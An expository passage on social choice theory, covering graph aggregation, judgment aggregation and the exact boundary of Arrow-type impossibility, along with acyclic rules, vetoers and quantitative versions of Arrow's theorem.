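The clustering that puts every item in its own cluster is useless for understanding data, so we might exclude it, both as a ballot and as a result. Endriss and Grandi show that this leaves only dictatorships. Suppose there are two oligarchs, and one submits 12|3 and the other 13|2. They have no link in common, so the result is 1|2|3, which we have excluded. The same argument works with more items if both oligarchs put each extra item in its own cluster, and with more oligarchs if some submit 12|3 and the rest submit 13|2. So there can be only one oligarch, who is a dictator.

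Endriss and Grandi call the excluded property triviality and take the requirement from the table, where a nontrivial graph has at least one edge. But every clustering meets that requirement, because it contains every loop. The requirement must instead be that at least two different items belong together. To show that this property is disjunctive, we can use the links between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3. If nobody links any other pair, the rule must accept one of these two. The edges (x,y) and (y,x), which show that nontriviality is disjunctive, don't work here because a symmetric graph contains both or neither.

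The theorem is stated for three or more items, but it needs at least four. To show that the overlap of two winning coalitions is also winning, the proof uses a case where voters outside both coalitions link none of the items 1, 2 and 3. These voters can submit 14|2|3 if there is a fourth item, but with only three items their ballot would have to be 1|2|3.

With three items and three voters, the odd-number rule meets all the conditions without a dictator. Each of the four permitted clusterings, 12|3, 13|2, 1|23 and 123, has one link or three, so three ballots contain an odd number of links in total. An odd number of pairs are therefore linked by an odd number of voters. The result has one link or three, so it is a permitted clustering.

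Endriss and Grandi conclude that no useful algorithm for consensus clustering can decide each pair of items independently. This is true if there are at least four items and we rule out the clustering that puts every item in its own cluster. If we allow that clustering, we can link only the pairs that all the algorithms link. This may suit a cautious analyst, but a single poor algorithm can then break up every cluster.

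### Rankings with a best or a worst element

A person may be unable to rank a flat of 80 square metres for 100,000 euros against one of 50 square metres for 60,000 euros. Pini, Rossi and colleagues give this example in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (2009), where they study rankings with such gaps. For these rankings, the Oligarchy Theorem allows rules with several oligarchs. Pini and colleagues ask what happens if the collective ranking must have a best element, which is at least as good as every other alternative, or a worst element, which is at most as good as every other.

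Endriss and Grandi apply the Dictatorship Theorem because the requirement that a ranking have a best or worst element is disjunctive. Suppose a ranking places x above z and, apart from loops, may contain only two other edges, (x,y) and (y,z). With neither edge, y is unranked against x and z, so there is no best or worst element. Adding (x,y) makes x the best, and adding (y,z) makes z the worst, so the ranking must contain at least one of them. Two oligarchs would also violate the requirement, since they could submit x > y > z and z > y > x and leave all three alternatives unranked.

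An even weaker requirement also forces a single dictator. Suppose each voter compares at least one pair of different alternatives, and the collective ranking must also compare at least one pair. If there were several oligarchs, one could rank only x above y while the others ranked only y above x, and the collective ranking would then compare nothing.

Pini and colleagues state a different theorem. They let voters submit any incomplete ranking, restrict only the result, and assume ordinary IIA and the Pareto principle. They conclude that some voter is a "weak dictator", meaning that whenever this voter strictly prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y or leaves the two unranked. This power can be modest. For example, every voter is a weak dictator under the rule that ranks one alternative above another only when all voters do.

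But no rule meets the conditions of their theorem. By IIA, the rule always gives the same result for a pair that no voter ranks. Suppose it puts x at least as high as z when no voter ranks the two. If every voter ranks y above x and leaves z unranked, the result puts y above x, and x at least as high as z, so y is strictly above z. The same argument with x and y exchanged puts x strictly above z. So if the rule ranks a pair that no voter ranks, it must put the lower one strictly below every other alternative that no voter compares it with.

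Now let every voter rank z above y and leave x unranked. The result puts x above z and z above y, so it puts x above y. By the same reasoning, y must be strictly below z whenever no voter ranks those two. But we have just shown that y is strictly above z in that case. So the rule must leave a pair unranked whenever no voter ranks it. If no voter ranks anything, the result has neither a best nor a worst element.

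In Endriss and Grandi's version, every ballot must also have a best or a worst element. They describe this version as slightly stronger, but the theorem needs the restriction on ballots, because without it no rule satisfies the other conditions. They also assume IIE. If IIA is assumed instead, the two steps that recovered Arrow's theorem for ballots with ties still work, and together they show that there is a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail.

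### Plausibility and belief merging

Researchers in artificial intelligence have used similar rankings to model commonsense reasoning. In a standard example, Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Each rule of thumb gives a ranking of the possible conclusions by plausibility, and the reasoner has to combine the rankings.

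In 1991 Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman used an Arrow-style theorem to explain why attempts to unify such patterns of reasoning had failed. They required the result to compare two conclusions whenever at least one of the input rankings does, instead of requiring completeness. Endriss and Grandi derive from their own theorem that only a dictatorship could meet this condition along with the three axioms. But a dictatorship violates the condition when the dictator leaves a pair unranked and another voter ranks it, because the result then leaves the pair unranked. So with two or more voters, no rule meets the condition and all three axioms.

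In a 2003 paper on merging the beliefs of several agents, Pedrito Maynard-Zhang and Daniel Lehmann found reasonable rules by replacing completeness with negative transitivity and weakening independence. They regarded both changes as important, but the table suggests that the first was not. Negative transitivity is disjunctive, like completeness, and together with transitivity it still leaves only dictatorships under IIE, unanimity and groundedness.

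If the rankings are reflexive, as Endriss and Grandi describe them, the first change gives up nothing. Negative transitivity applied to the loop at x says that every z has an edge from x or to x, so the ranking is complete. Without reflexivity, a negatively transitive graph can have gaps, but two oligarchs still cannot preserve the property:

| Graph | (x,y) | (x,z) | (z,y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First oligarch | yes | yes | no |
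| Second oligarch | yes | no | yes |
| Collective graph | yes | no | no |

Both oligarchs' graphs are transitive and negatively transitive. The collective graph has an edge from x to y, but none from x to z or from z to y.

The weaker independence condition must therefore have made the rules possible. According to Endriss and Grandi, the change is substantial, since a rule may now violate independence whenever following independence would lead to what Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann call a conflict.

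### Connectedness

Connectedness is the only property in the table with all three meta-properties, so it leaves only dictatorships without help from any other property. It comes from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which has a formula for connectedness but none for completeness. All three meta-properties follow from the same requirement under different side conditions:

| Side conditions | What connectedness then forces | Meta-property |
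|---|---|---|
| (x,z) is present and (z,y) is absent | (x,y) forces (y,z) | contagious |
| (y,z) is absent | (x,y) and (x,z) together force (z,y) | implicative |
| (x,y) and (x,z) are present | at least one of (y,z) and (z,y) | disjunctive |

The third row also shows why oligarchies can fail to preserve connectedness, as in the earlier example where two voters both have the edges (x,y) and (x,z) but join y and z in opposite directions. That example needs loops because the definition allows y and z to be the same vertex, so every vertex with an incoming edge must have a loop.

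Majority voting does not preserve connectedness either. Suppose three voters include all loops. Voter 1 adds (x,y), voter 2 adds (x,y), (x,z) and (y,z), and voter 3 adds (x,z). All three graphs are connected. The majority accepts (x,y) and (x,z), but only voter 2 supports (y,z) and nobody supports (z,y). Endriss and Grandi's 2016 paper lists connectedness among the properties that majority voting preserves when the number of voters is odd. This contradicts a theorem in the same paper, and Endriss and Grandi had already shown in 2012 that the only fixed-quota rules that preserve connectedness are those that accept every edge or none.

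### Merging argument graphs

We can also represent a debate as a graph, with arguments as vertices and an edge from each argument to every argument it attacks. Phan Minh Dung introduced this model in 1995. People may disagree about which attacks are valid, so a group may want to merge its members' graphs before deciding which arguments to accept. In 2018 Endriss and Grandi reported that their approach had already produced new results on this problem.

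In a graph without cycles, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is attacked by a standing argument. It seems reasonable to require that if an argument a stands in everyone's graph, it also stands in the merged one. Majority voting does not ensure this. Suppose three people agree that b attacks a. One thinks that c attacks b, another that d does, and the third that e does. Argument a stands in all three graphs, but none of the attacks on b has a majority. In the merged graph, b attacks a and nothing attacks b, so a does not stand.

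The requirement that a stands is both disjunctive and implicative if there are at least four arguments:

- It is disjunctive because, if b attacks a and the only other possible attacks are those of c and d on b, at least one of these two must be present.
- It is implicative because, if c attacks b, then attacks by b on a and by d on c together force d to attack b, provided there are no other attacks. Otherwise d defeats c, nothing defeats b, and b defeats a.

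The graphs that the richness conditions require also exist, so the version of the Dictatorship Theorem for neutral rules applies. Any neutral rule that satisfies IIE, unanimity and groundedness, and that always preserves a standing that holds in everyone's graph, must copy one person's graph, except possibly for arguments' attacks on themselves. The theorems don't apply if a group only wants the merged graph to have no cycles, because acyclicity has none of the three meta-properties.

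## Judgment aggregation and the exact boundary of the impossibility

The three meta-properties are sufficient but not necessary for an impossibility, since a graph property may lack one of them and still allow only dictatorships. The exact boundary comes from a more general setting, in which each voter answers the same list of yes/no questions, a constraint determines which combinations of answers are permitted, and the group must answer the same questions under the same constraint.

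The economist Robert Wilson proposed this setting in 1975 to extend Arrow's theorem beyond preferences. It also covers judgment aggregation, the problem of combining people's judgments on logically connected statements, which Christian List and Philip Pettit first treated formally in 2002. Dietrich and List give the example of a committee that has to judge three statements about carbon dioxide emissions:

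| | Emissions are above a threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two statements and rejects what follows from them.

### Rankings as lists of answers

A ranking of three alternatives without ties is also a list of answers. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, use three digits much like D'Antoni's, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The questions are whether x is above y, whether y is above z, and whether x is above z:

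| List | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 111 | x > y > z |
| 101 | x > z > y |
| 011 | y > x > z |
| 010 | y > z > x |
| 100 | z > x > y |
| 000 | z > y > x |
| 110 | cycle: x above y, y above z, z above x |
| 001 | cycle: y above x, x above z, z above y |

D'Antoni's third question is whether z is above x, which flips the last digit and makes 111 and 000 the two excluded lists.

Arrow's conditions carry over. Independence means the group's answer to a question depends only on the voters' answers to that question. Unanimity means that if all voters give the same answer, yes or no, the group gives it too, so this condition covers both the unanimity and groundedness conditions for graphs. A dictator is a voter whose list the group always adopts.

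### Conditional entailment and total blockedness

A minimal conflict is an inconsistent set of answers that becomes consistent if we drop any one of them. For rankings, "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x" form a minimal conflict. One answer conditionally entails another if some minimal conflict contains the first answer and the opposite of the second. The remaining answers in the conflict are the side conditions. For example, "x above y" entails "x above z" given "y above z".

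Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, call a constraint totally blocked if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every answer to every other, including its own opposite. For rankings, this chain leads from "x above y" to "y above x":

| Answer | Side condition | Entailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| x above y | z above x | z above y |
| z above y | y above x | z above x |
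| z above x | y above z | y above x |

Endriss and Grandi follow the same chain, from (x,y) through (z,y) and (z,x) to (y,x), to prove neutrality. Dietrich and List use its mirror image, through (x,z) and (y,z).

As in the proof of the Neutrality Lemma, a coalition that wins one answer also wins every answer entailed by that answer. Each ballot in this proof differs from the minimal conflict in exactly one answer, so the ballots always exist. Contagiousness requires a separate richness condition to guarantee that the ballots exist.

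Contagiousness covers only how accepting one edge forces accepting another. Total blockedness also covers entailments from yes to no and from no to yes, so the same coalitions win every answer. Since the group always answers either yes or no, for any coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both. The proof of the Dictatorship Theorem needed disjunctiveness to establish this.

Nehring and Puppe study monotone rules, under which the group never abandons an answer because a voter has switched to it. They prove that dictatorships are the only monotone rules that satisfy independence and unanimity if and only if the constraint is totally blocked.

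### An impossibility that the meta-properties miss

One of Nehring and Puppe's examples is the election of a committee with a minimum and a maximum size. Suppose voters must elect one or two of three candidates. If three voters submit the committees {A,B}, {B,C} and {A,C}, majority voting elects all three candidates. If they submit {A}, {B} and {C}, it elects nobody.

The only excluded lists of answers are 111 and 000, the same two as for rankings when the third question is whether z is above x. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that any rule that decides candidate by candidate and respects unanimity is a dictatorship.

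We can turn this constraint into a property of graphs on three vertices by replacing the three candidates with the three possible links between vertices. A graph has the property if it has no loops, every edge also runs in the opposite direction, and one or two of the three pairs are linked. The property is neither contagious nor implicative. Two links can force the third to be absent, and the absence of two can force the third to be present, but the presence of links never forces another link. Endriss and Grandi's theorems therefore do not apply, even though only dictatorships are possible.

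### The parity exception

Without monotonicity, total blockedness is not enough. Suppose the only permitted lists are 000, 011, 101 and 110, which all have an even number of yeses. The questions might be whether Ann will come to a party, whether Bob will, and whether exactly one of them will. Any two answers determine the third, and either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to another. With the right answer to the third question as a side condition, any answer to one question can therefore entail either answer to another, so the constraint is totally blocked.

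Three voters can nevertheless combine their answers without a dictator if the group says yes whenever an odd number of them do:

| | Ann | Bob | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority result is that both will come and that exactly one will. The parity rule, also called the odd-number rule, returns 000, which is permitted. It always returns a permitted list: each ballot contains an even number of yeses, so the three ballots together do too, and the number of questions with an odd number of yes votes must then be even. The rule satisfies independence and unanimity but is not monotone.

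Dokow and Holzman call such a set of lists affine, meaning that it can be defined entirely by conditions on whether the number of yeses to certain questions is even or odd. Equivalently, combining any three permitted lists, with a yes to each question that has an odd number of yeses among the three, always gives a permitted list. The size of an affine set is always a power of two. The set of rankings of three or more alternatives is never affine, because its size (6, 24, 120 and so on) is divisible by three.

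The exception allows only a narrow class of rules. Dokow and Holzman show that if a set is both totally blocked and affine, every rule that satisfies independence and unanimity is based on a fixed group with an odd number of voters, and the outcome on each issue is yes when an odd number of them vote yes. With three voters there are four such rules, three of which are dictatorships.

The odd-number rule also works for clusterings of three items when we exclude the one without links, because the four remaining clusterings form an affine set.

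### The exact boundary

Dokow and Holzman assume finitely many questions, each of which can receive either answer. They show that the set of permitted lists is totally blocked and not affine if and only if every rule that satisfies independence and unanimity, for any finite number of voters, is a dictatorship.

The proof that these conditions leave only dictatorships has four steps:

1. Total blockedness makes the same coalitions win every answer.
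2. Some minimal conflict has at least three answers. If all had two, entailments would need no side conditions, and the chain from an answer to its opposite would make that answer impossible.
3. Suppose a winning coalition splits into A and B, which both lose. Take three answers p, q and r from such a conflict. The members of A reject only p, the members of B reject only q, and everyone else rejects only r. The complements of A and B win p and q, and A and B together win r. The group then gives all the conflicting answers, which is impossible. So A or B wins, and repeated splitting leads to a single winning voter.
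4. If the set is not affine, some minimal conflict becomes permissible when we reverse two of its answers, p and q. Suppose C wins but a larger coalition D loses. The members of C accept p and reject q, the other members of D reject both, and everyone outside D accepts q and rejects p. C wins p, and the complement of D wins q, which again produces the conflict. So a winning coalition still wins when others join it, and the single winning voter is a dictator.

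The fourth step works for rankings because reversing the first two preferences in the cycle "x above y, y above z, z above x" gives the ranking z > y > x. It fails for the party because every minimal conflict has an odd number of yeses, and reversing two answers keeps that number odd.

For the other direction, the parity rule for three voters shows that affine sets allow a rule without a dictator. If a set is not totally blocked, we can divide all the answers into two non-empty classes so that no answer in the first entails one in the second. Voter 1 decides the questions whose answers are both in the first class, and voter 2 decides those whose answers are both in the second. If a question has one answer in each class, the group gives the answer in the first class whenever at least one voter does.

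In one of Dokow and Holzman's examples, the questions are whether p is true, whether q is true, and whether both are. A no never entails a yes here, so the noes form one class and the yeses another. Every rule that satisfies the conditions is an oligarchy in which the group says yes only when every oligarch does. Adding the question whether at least one of p and q is true can make an oligarchy's answers inconsistent. If one of two oligarchs accepts only p and the other only q, the new question is the only one both answer yes, so the group rejects p and q but says that at least one is true. The enlarged set is totally blocked and not affine, so only dictatorships satisfy the conditions.

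A rule without a single dictator can still be unfair, because different voters may dictate different questions. Suppose voters must elect at least one of four candidates, but no more than two of the first three. Nehring and Puppe show that every monotone rule for this election that satisfies independence and unanimity lets a single voter decide at least one question. They also show that monotone rules that treat all voters alike exist for every number of voters if and only if no question has chains of entailments leading both from yes to no and from no to yes.

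Considering two or three voters is enough to determine whether any rule without a dictator exists. According to *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019), such a rule exists if and only if there is one for two voters or the set is closed under combining three lists by parity. *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (2015) proves that a set is totally blocked if and only if the only rules for two voters are dictatorships, even when questions have more than two possible answers.

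### Dietrich and List's version

Dietrich and List independently proved almost the same theorem. Their questions are statements, possibly infinitely many, in any logic that meets a few basic conditions. They make two main assumptions about the statements. The first is path-connectedness, which for a finite number of statements is the same as total blockedness. The second is that some minimal conflict becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its statements. Dietrich and List credit Ron Holzman with observing that the second assumption is equivalent to not being affine.

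The result covers rules that accept every profile of consistent and complete judgments and always return consistent and complete judgments. Under the two assumptions, such a rule satisfies independence and unanimity if and only if it is a dictatorship.

Conversely, if either assumption fails, a rule without a dictator exists, provided that there are at least three voters, finitely many statements, and at least one statement that can be either true or false. The parity exception requires at least three voters because two voters have no odd-numbered group larger than one. With two voters and a totally blocked affine set, the only possible rules are therefore dictatorships.

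Later work extended these results. Mario Szegedy and Yixin Xu, in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (2015), treated questions with more than two answers. Yuval Filmus, in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025), removed the unanimity condition. Filmus also formalizes the main results in Lean, a proof-checking program.

### Nehring's derivation of Arrow's theorem

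Nehring (2002), in *Arrow's Theorem as a Corollary*, derives a version of Arrow's theorem from the result for monotone rules. Ties are allowed, and for each pair the question is whether a is at least as good as b. Transitivity gives the minimal conflict of accepting (a,b), accepting (b,c) and rejecting (a,c). Completeness gives the minimal conflict of rejecting both (a,b) and (b,a). Four kinds of entailment follow:

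| From | To | Side condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept (a,b) | accept (a,c) | accept (b,c) | transitivity |
| reject (a,c) | reject (a,b) | accept (b,c) | transitivity |
| accept (a,b) | reject (b,c) | reject (a,c) | transitivity |
| reject (a,b) | accept (b,a) | none | completeness |

Entailments of the first kind connect all acceptances to each other, and those of the second kind connect all rejections. The other two kinds lead from acceptances to rejections and from rejections to acceptances. The constraint is therefore totally blocked, and only dictatorships remain. Without completeness, no chain of entailments leads from a rejection to an acceptance. Nehring notes that a version of Gibbard's oligarchy theorem follows easily in that case.

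The derivation assumes more than Arrow did. Nehring requires that if x is collectively at least as good as y, it remains so in every profile where all the voters who considered x at least as good as y still do. He calls this slightly stronger than IIA. Majority voting violates the additional requirement, although Nehring says he knows of no motivated rule that does. Under majority voting, x can lose to y merely because some of x's supporters become indifferent, which is also why majority voting violates IIE.

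Without ties, this problem disappears. Dokow and Holzman's theorem then gives Arrow's theorem without assuming monotonicity, since rankings are totally blocked and not affine.

### Barberà's theorem

Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, generalises Arrow's theorem in a different direction. Voters still submit rankings without ties, but the outcome can be any kind of object, such as a ranking or a single winner. For each pair of alternatives x and y, the voters' rankings of x against y select one of two sets of outcomes. The final outcome is the only one in all the selected sets. If outcomes are rankings, one set contains those with x above y and the other those with y above x. If the outcome is a single winner, one set contains every alternative except x and the other every alternative except y, so each pairwise comparison eliminates one alternative.

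Barberà calls a rule restricted if some partial decisions that affect the outcome cannot be combined. He calls it flexible if, at some profile, the decisions on two overlapping pairs both affect the outcome regardless of the decision on the third pair. With at least three alternatives, a restricted and flexible rule that works pair by pair depends on only one voter's preferences.

The proof considers a profile in which voter 1 can reverse the decision on x and y by swapping two neighbours on their ballot, and voter 2 can do the same for y and z. All four combinations of these decisions can then occur, but at least one of them matches no possible outcome. If the outcome is a ranking with x above z, it cannot also place z above y and y above x. So the same voter must control both pairs, and Barberà extends this voter's power to all pairs and profiles.

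Four classical results follow:

| Result | Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | a ranking | the Pareto principle makes the rule flexible and the powerful voter a dictator |
| Wilson's theorem, which drops the Pareto principle | a ranking | if every pair can come out either way, the group always follows one voter or always reverses that voter's ranking |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem | a single winner | if at least three alternatives can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, there is a dictator |
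| Sen's "Paretian liberal" | a relation without cycles | two people cannot each decide a pair of their own if the rule also respects unanimous preferences |

Sen's result needs only the step that rules out two voters having such power at the same profile. Barberà calls the result's connection with the other three more problematic because Sen's model is debated.

The theorem covers only collective rankings without ties, because it allows only two possible decisions on each pair. Its conditions are sufficient for an impossibility, whereas Dokow and Holzman's are both necessary and sufficient.

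### Endriss and Grandi's conjecture

Endriss and Grandi conjecture that their Dictatorship Theorem follows from Dokow and Holzman's. Proving this would require showing that any graph property with all three meta-properties is totally blocked and not affine. They expect such a proof to be at least as technical as their own and much less useful for teaching.

No published paper seems to have settled the conjecture, but it has a short proof for graphs whose loops are fixed, as they are in rankings. Suppose a property is contagious from (x,y) to (z,w). Then accepting (x,y) and rejecting (z,w) conflicts with the side conditions. The graphs E₀ and E₁ show that the conflict disappears if we drop either answer, so every minimal conflict among these answers and conditions contains both answers. Accepting (x,y) therefore conditionally entails accepting (z,w).

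The same reasoning works for the other meta-properties. Accepting e₁ entails rejecting e₂ if the property is implicative, and rejecting e₁ entails accepting e₂ if it is disjunctive. Contagiousness connects all acceptances, and the contrapositives of the same entailments connect all rejections, so the property is totally blocked.

The property is also not affine. In an affine set, reversing two answers in a minimal conflict never gives a permitted combination. Implicativeness gives a minimal conflict that accepts e₁ and e₂ and rejects e₃. Reversing the answers on e₁ and e₂ rejects all three edges, which is permitted because the graph E₀ contains none of them.

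The step that connects all acceptances has the same gap as the definition of contagiousness for exactly three vertices, but this does not affect transitivity. The argument is shorter than Endriss and Grandi expected, although it relies on Dokow and Holzman's theorem for the rest of the proof.

Endriss and Grandi prefer conditions that are easy to check to the logically strongest theorems. Their approach is most useful for familiar properties of graphs, where we can check the richness conditions and then read the answer from their table of twelve properties. Showing total blockedness instead requires finding enough conditional entailments, which Nehring and Puppe consider fairly straightforward in most cases.

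Showing that a rule without a dictator exists can be harder, because it may require checking all the entailments. Nehring and Puppe's shortcut is to look for an answer whose only minimal conflict is with its own opposite. Such an answer entails nothing, so the constraint is not totally blocked. In the election with four candidates, electing the fourth is such an answer, since it never breaks either requirement. The meta-properties cannot be used to show that a rule without a dictator exists, because a property that lacks them may still allow only dictatorships, as in the example with one or two links.

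## What remains when transitivity or independence is loosened

The exact boundary in judgment aggregation applies to rules that decide each question separately and never give an inconsistent result. Critics of Arrow's theorem have tried relaxing both requirements.

### Ruling out only cycles

Acyclicity requires only that strict preferences never run in a circle, with x above y, y above z, and so on back to x. With finitely many alternatives, this is exactly what a group needs to find an unbeaten alternative in every set. Acyclicity is weaker than quasi-transitivity because it allows x to beat y and y to beat z while x and z tie.

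Endriss and Grandi's theorems do not apply to acyclicity. Deleting an edge from an acyclic graph never creates a cycle, so acyclicity never forces an edge to be present.

Some acyclic rules have no oligarchs. Suppose four voters rank three alternatives without ties, and the rule ranks x strictly above y if at least three voters prefer x, and otherwise ties them. The result need not be transitive, but it never contains a cycle. Each of the three links in a cycle could have at most one opponent, so at least one of the four voters would support all three links, which no ranking does. The rule treats all voters alike, and nobody has a veto, since the other three can outvote any single voter.

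With a fourth alternative, the rule can produce a cycle. If the voters submit x > y > z > w, y > z > w > x, z > w > x > y and w > x > y > z, three of them prefer x to y, three prefer y to z, three prefer z to w, and three prefer w to x. Packel (1980), in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, proves that if any q of n voters can make one alternative beat another, there can be at most (n − 1)/(n − q) alternatives, rounded down. He proves this for rules that choose alternatives instead of ranking them, but the same limit holds for rankings. With 100 voters, five alternatives require a quota of at least 81, and ten require at least 91.

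### The return of the veto

A vetoer is a voter whose strict preference for x over y always keeps y from ranking strictly above x. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, studied rules that are neutral and monotone, where monotone means that x never loses its place above y because voters have moved x up. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023) state the resulting theorem in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*. If there are at least as many alternatives as voters, every such rule that satisfies IIA and always returns a complete and acyclic relation has a vetoer. The theorem does not assume the Pareto principle.

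The proof generalizes the four-voter example. Suppose there are n voters, no ties on the ballots, and nobody with a veto. Then the other n − 1 voters can overrule any one voter on some pair, and by neutrality and monotonicity on every pair. We arrange n alternatives in a circle and let each voter rank them in order around it, starting from a different alternative. For each pair of neighbours, n − 1 voters then prefer the first to the second and one disagrees, so the social preference follows the n − 1 voters and forms a cycle. The construction needs one alternative per voter.

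The same argument works for groups. If we divide the voters into at most as many groups as there are alternatives, at least one group has a veto whenever its members agree. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, apply this to five candidates and five groups of equal size. If the rule treats all voters alike, any fifth of the electorate can then block any defeat. (They state the condition as "at least" as many groups, but the three-out-of-four rule is a counterexample, since none of its four one-voter groups has a veto.)

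Blair and Pollak's *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982) drops neutrality and monotonicity and assumes only unrestricted domain, IIA and the Pareto principle. It proves that if there are more alternatives than voters, some voter can veto at least a critical number of pairwise decisions. This number depends on how many voters and alternatives there are. As the number of alternatives grows, the share of pairs that some voter can veto approaches one. Kelsey's *Acyclic Choice without the Pareto Principle* (1984) extends the result by replacing the Pareto principle with weaker conditions.

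Without neutrality, the veto need not cover every pair. Suppose two voters rank x, y and z without ties. Voter 2 alone can put x above y, voter 1 alone can put x above z, and every other strict social preference requires both voters. A cycle through all three alternatives would include only one of the two preferences that a single voter decides. That voter would have to hold all three preferences in the cycle, which a ranking does not allow, so no cycle can arise. Each voter can veto five of the six possible strict social preferences, all except the one the other voter decides alone.

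Vetoers need not be oligarchs, because they may be unable to impose anything even when they all agree. If the UN Security Council compared proposals in pairs by its usual rule, for example, every winning coalition would contain the five permanent members, but those five would still need four more votes. Packel calls the voters who belong to every winning coalition a collegium.

The council's rule is acyclic for any number of proposals, because a cycle would require every permanent member to have cyclic preferences. Transitivity would require the permanent members to decide alone, but acyclicity only requires that any group of winning coalitions share a voter, as long as there are no more coalitions than alternatives. According to *Acyclic social choice from finite sets* (Banks 1995), Blau and Deb's theorem and Donald Brown's 1975 theorem on the existence of a collegium both follow from a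 single earlier characterisation of acyclic rules.

In most elections, voters far outnumber candidates, so these theorems do not guarantee a single vetoer. But rules without a vetoer leave many pairs tied. In *Limits of acyclic voting*, Duggan (2016) studies rules for three or more alternatives that satisfy IIA and the Pareto principle and are always acyclic. He proves that such a rule must give some voter a veto if a tie always breaks when roughly a third of the voters change their minds in the same direction. A two-thirds rule illustrates the limit. With 99 voters and a quota of 67, x and y tie if 33 voters prefer x. If another 33 switch to x, it has 66 supporters and the tie remains.

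Dropping completeness does not help when there are at least as many alternatives as voters. Bossert and colleagues let the collective preference leave some pairs unranked, but rule out every cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. They find that if the rule ever produces a strict collective preference, some voter can always prevent y from being ranked at least as good as x by strictly preferring x to y. Their proof assumes neutrality, monotonicity and independence for weak collective preferences.

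### Are cycles rare enough to ignore?

Arrow's theorem does not exclude a rule that violates transitivity once in a billion elections, and such a rule might be good enough in practice. If n voters choose independently and with equal probability among the six rankings of three alternatives, a single profile on which the rule violates transitivity occurs with probability 6⁻ⁿ, or about one in 60 million for ten voters.

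Mossel (2018), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, a paper first posted in 2009, proves that a large electorate cannot make the problem disappear. He assumes that voters choose among all rankings without ties independently and with equal probability. His theorem compares a given rule with the rules that satisfy IIA and always return a ranking without ties. Since he does not assume the Pareto principle, this class contains more than dictatorships. Each of its rules divides the alternatives into blocks in a fixed order:

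- Within a block of three or more, the rule always follows one voter or always reverses that voter's ranking.
- Within a block of two, any method may decide, as long as either alternative can come out on top.

For example, a rule may always rank x and y above z and w and let the majority decide within each pair.

The distance between two rules is the probability that they give different results for a random profile. For any ε > 0, let δ = e^(−C/ε²¹), where C is a fixed positive constant. Mossel proves that if a rule for k alternatives satisfies IIA and its probability of failing to return a ranking is below δ, then its distance from some rule in the class is less than k²ε. The value of δ does not depend on the number of voters.

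It follows that a rule satisfying IIA fails with probability at least δ if its distance from every dictatorship, including the reversed ones, exceeds k²ε and it ranks each alternative above each other one with probability at least k²ε. The failure rate of such a rule therefore cannot approach zero as the electorate grows. Under majority voting with three alternatives, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6 per cent with three voters towards about 8.8 per cent with very many.

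The proof restates Barberà's pivotal-voter argument in terms of probabilities. A voter's influence on a pair of alternatives is the probability that their opinion decides it. If one voter has substantial influence on x against y, and a different voter on y against z, then both are pivotal at once with a probability that does not shrink as the electorate grows. When both are pivotal, some pair of rankings by these two voters produces a cycle. If only one voter has substantial influence, the rule is close to a dictatorship or produces cycles noticeably often. If no voter does, the rule produces cycles at least as often as some threshold rule would, up to a small error, unless it almost always puts one alternative first or last.

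The guaranteed failure rate, δ, is tiny. With three alternatives, showing that a rule agrees with one in the class in 90 per cent of profiles requires ε = 1/90, which makes δ equal to e raised to about −C × 10⁴¹. Unless C is extremely small, the simple bound 6⁻ⁿ is larger for any real electorate. Mossel does not think his bound is optimal and expects δ to be some fixed power of ε.

He also proves a more useful bound that depends on the number of voters, n. For three alternatives and ε below 1/324, a rule that satisfies IIA and fails with probability below ε³/(36n³) is within a distance of 90ε of the class. With a thousand voters and ε = 1/1000, a rule with a failure rate below about 3 in 10²⁰ agrees with some rule in the class at least 91 per cent of the time.

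Gil Kalai had earlier proved a much stronger result for three alternatives and balanced rules, which rank each alternative of a pair first with probability one half. If such a rule produces an intransitive ranking with probability below ε, its distance from some dictatorship is below a constant times ε. Nathan Keller extended some of this work to other distributions of ballots and showed that no such proportional bound holds for unbalanced rules.

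These results do not show that cycles are common in real elections. Mossel's theorem allows some rankings to be more likely than others, but it requires voters to choose independently, with every ranking possible and as likely as its reverse. Real voters often share a political spectrum, and if their preferences are single-peaked and their number is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. A better rule for deciding pairs cannot remove cycles, so they can be rare only because of how voters' preferences are distributed.

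### Withdrawing a preference without reversing it

We can weaken independence instead of transitivity. In 1987 Nick Baigent proposed a condition now called weak IIA. If every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, society may put x strictly above y in one and tie them in the other, but it may not reverse their order. The Borda count violates even this condition, because one voter can reverse society's order of A and B by ranking B further below A.

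With three alternatives, an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots, society can adopt the majority ranking if there is one and otherwise declare all three alternatives tied. This rule ranks x above y only if a majority prefers x to y, so weak IIA holds. If everyone prefers x to y and a majority prefers y to z, that majority also prefers x to z. A majority cycle therefore cannot contain a unanimous preference, so the Pareto principle holds too. The rule always produces a weak order, and nobody has a veto.

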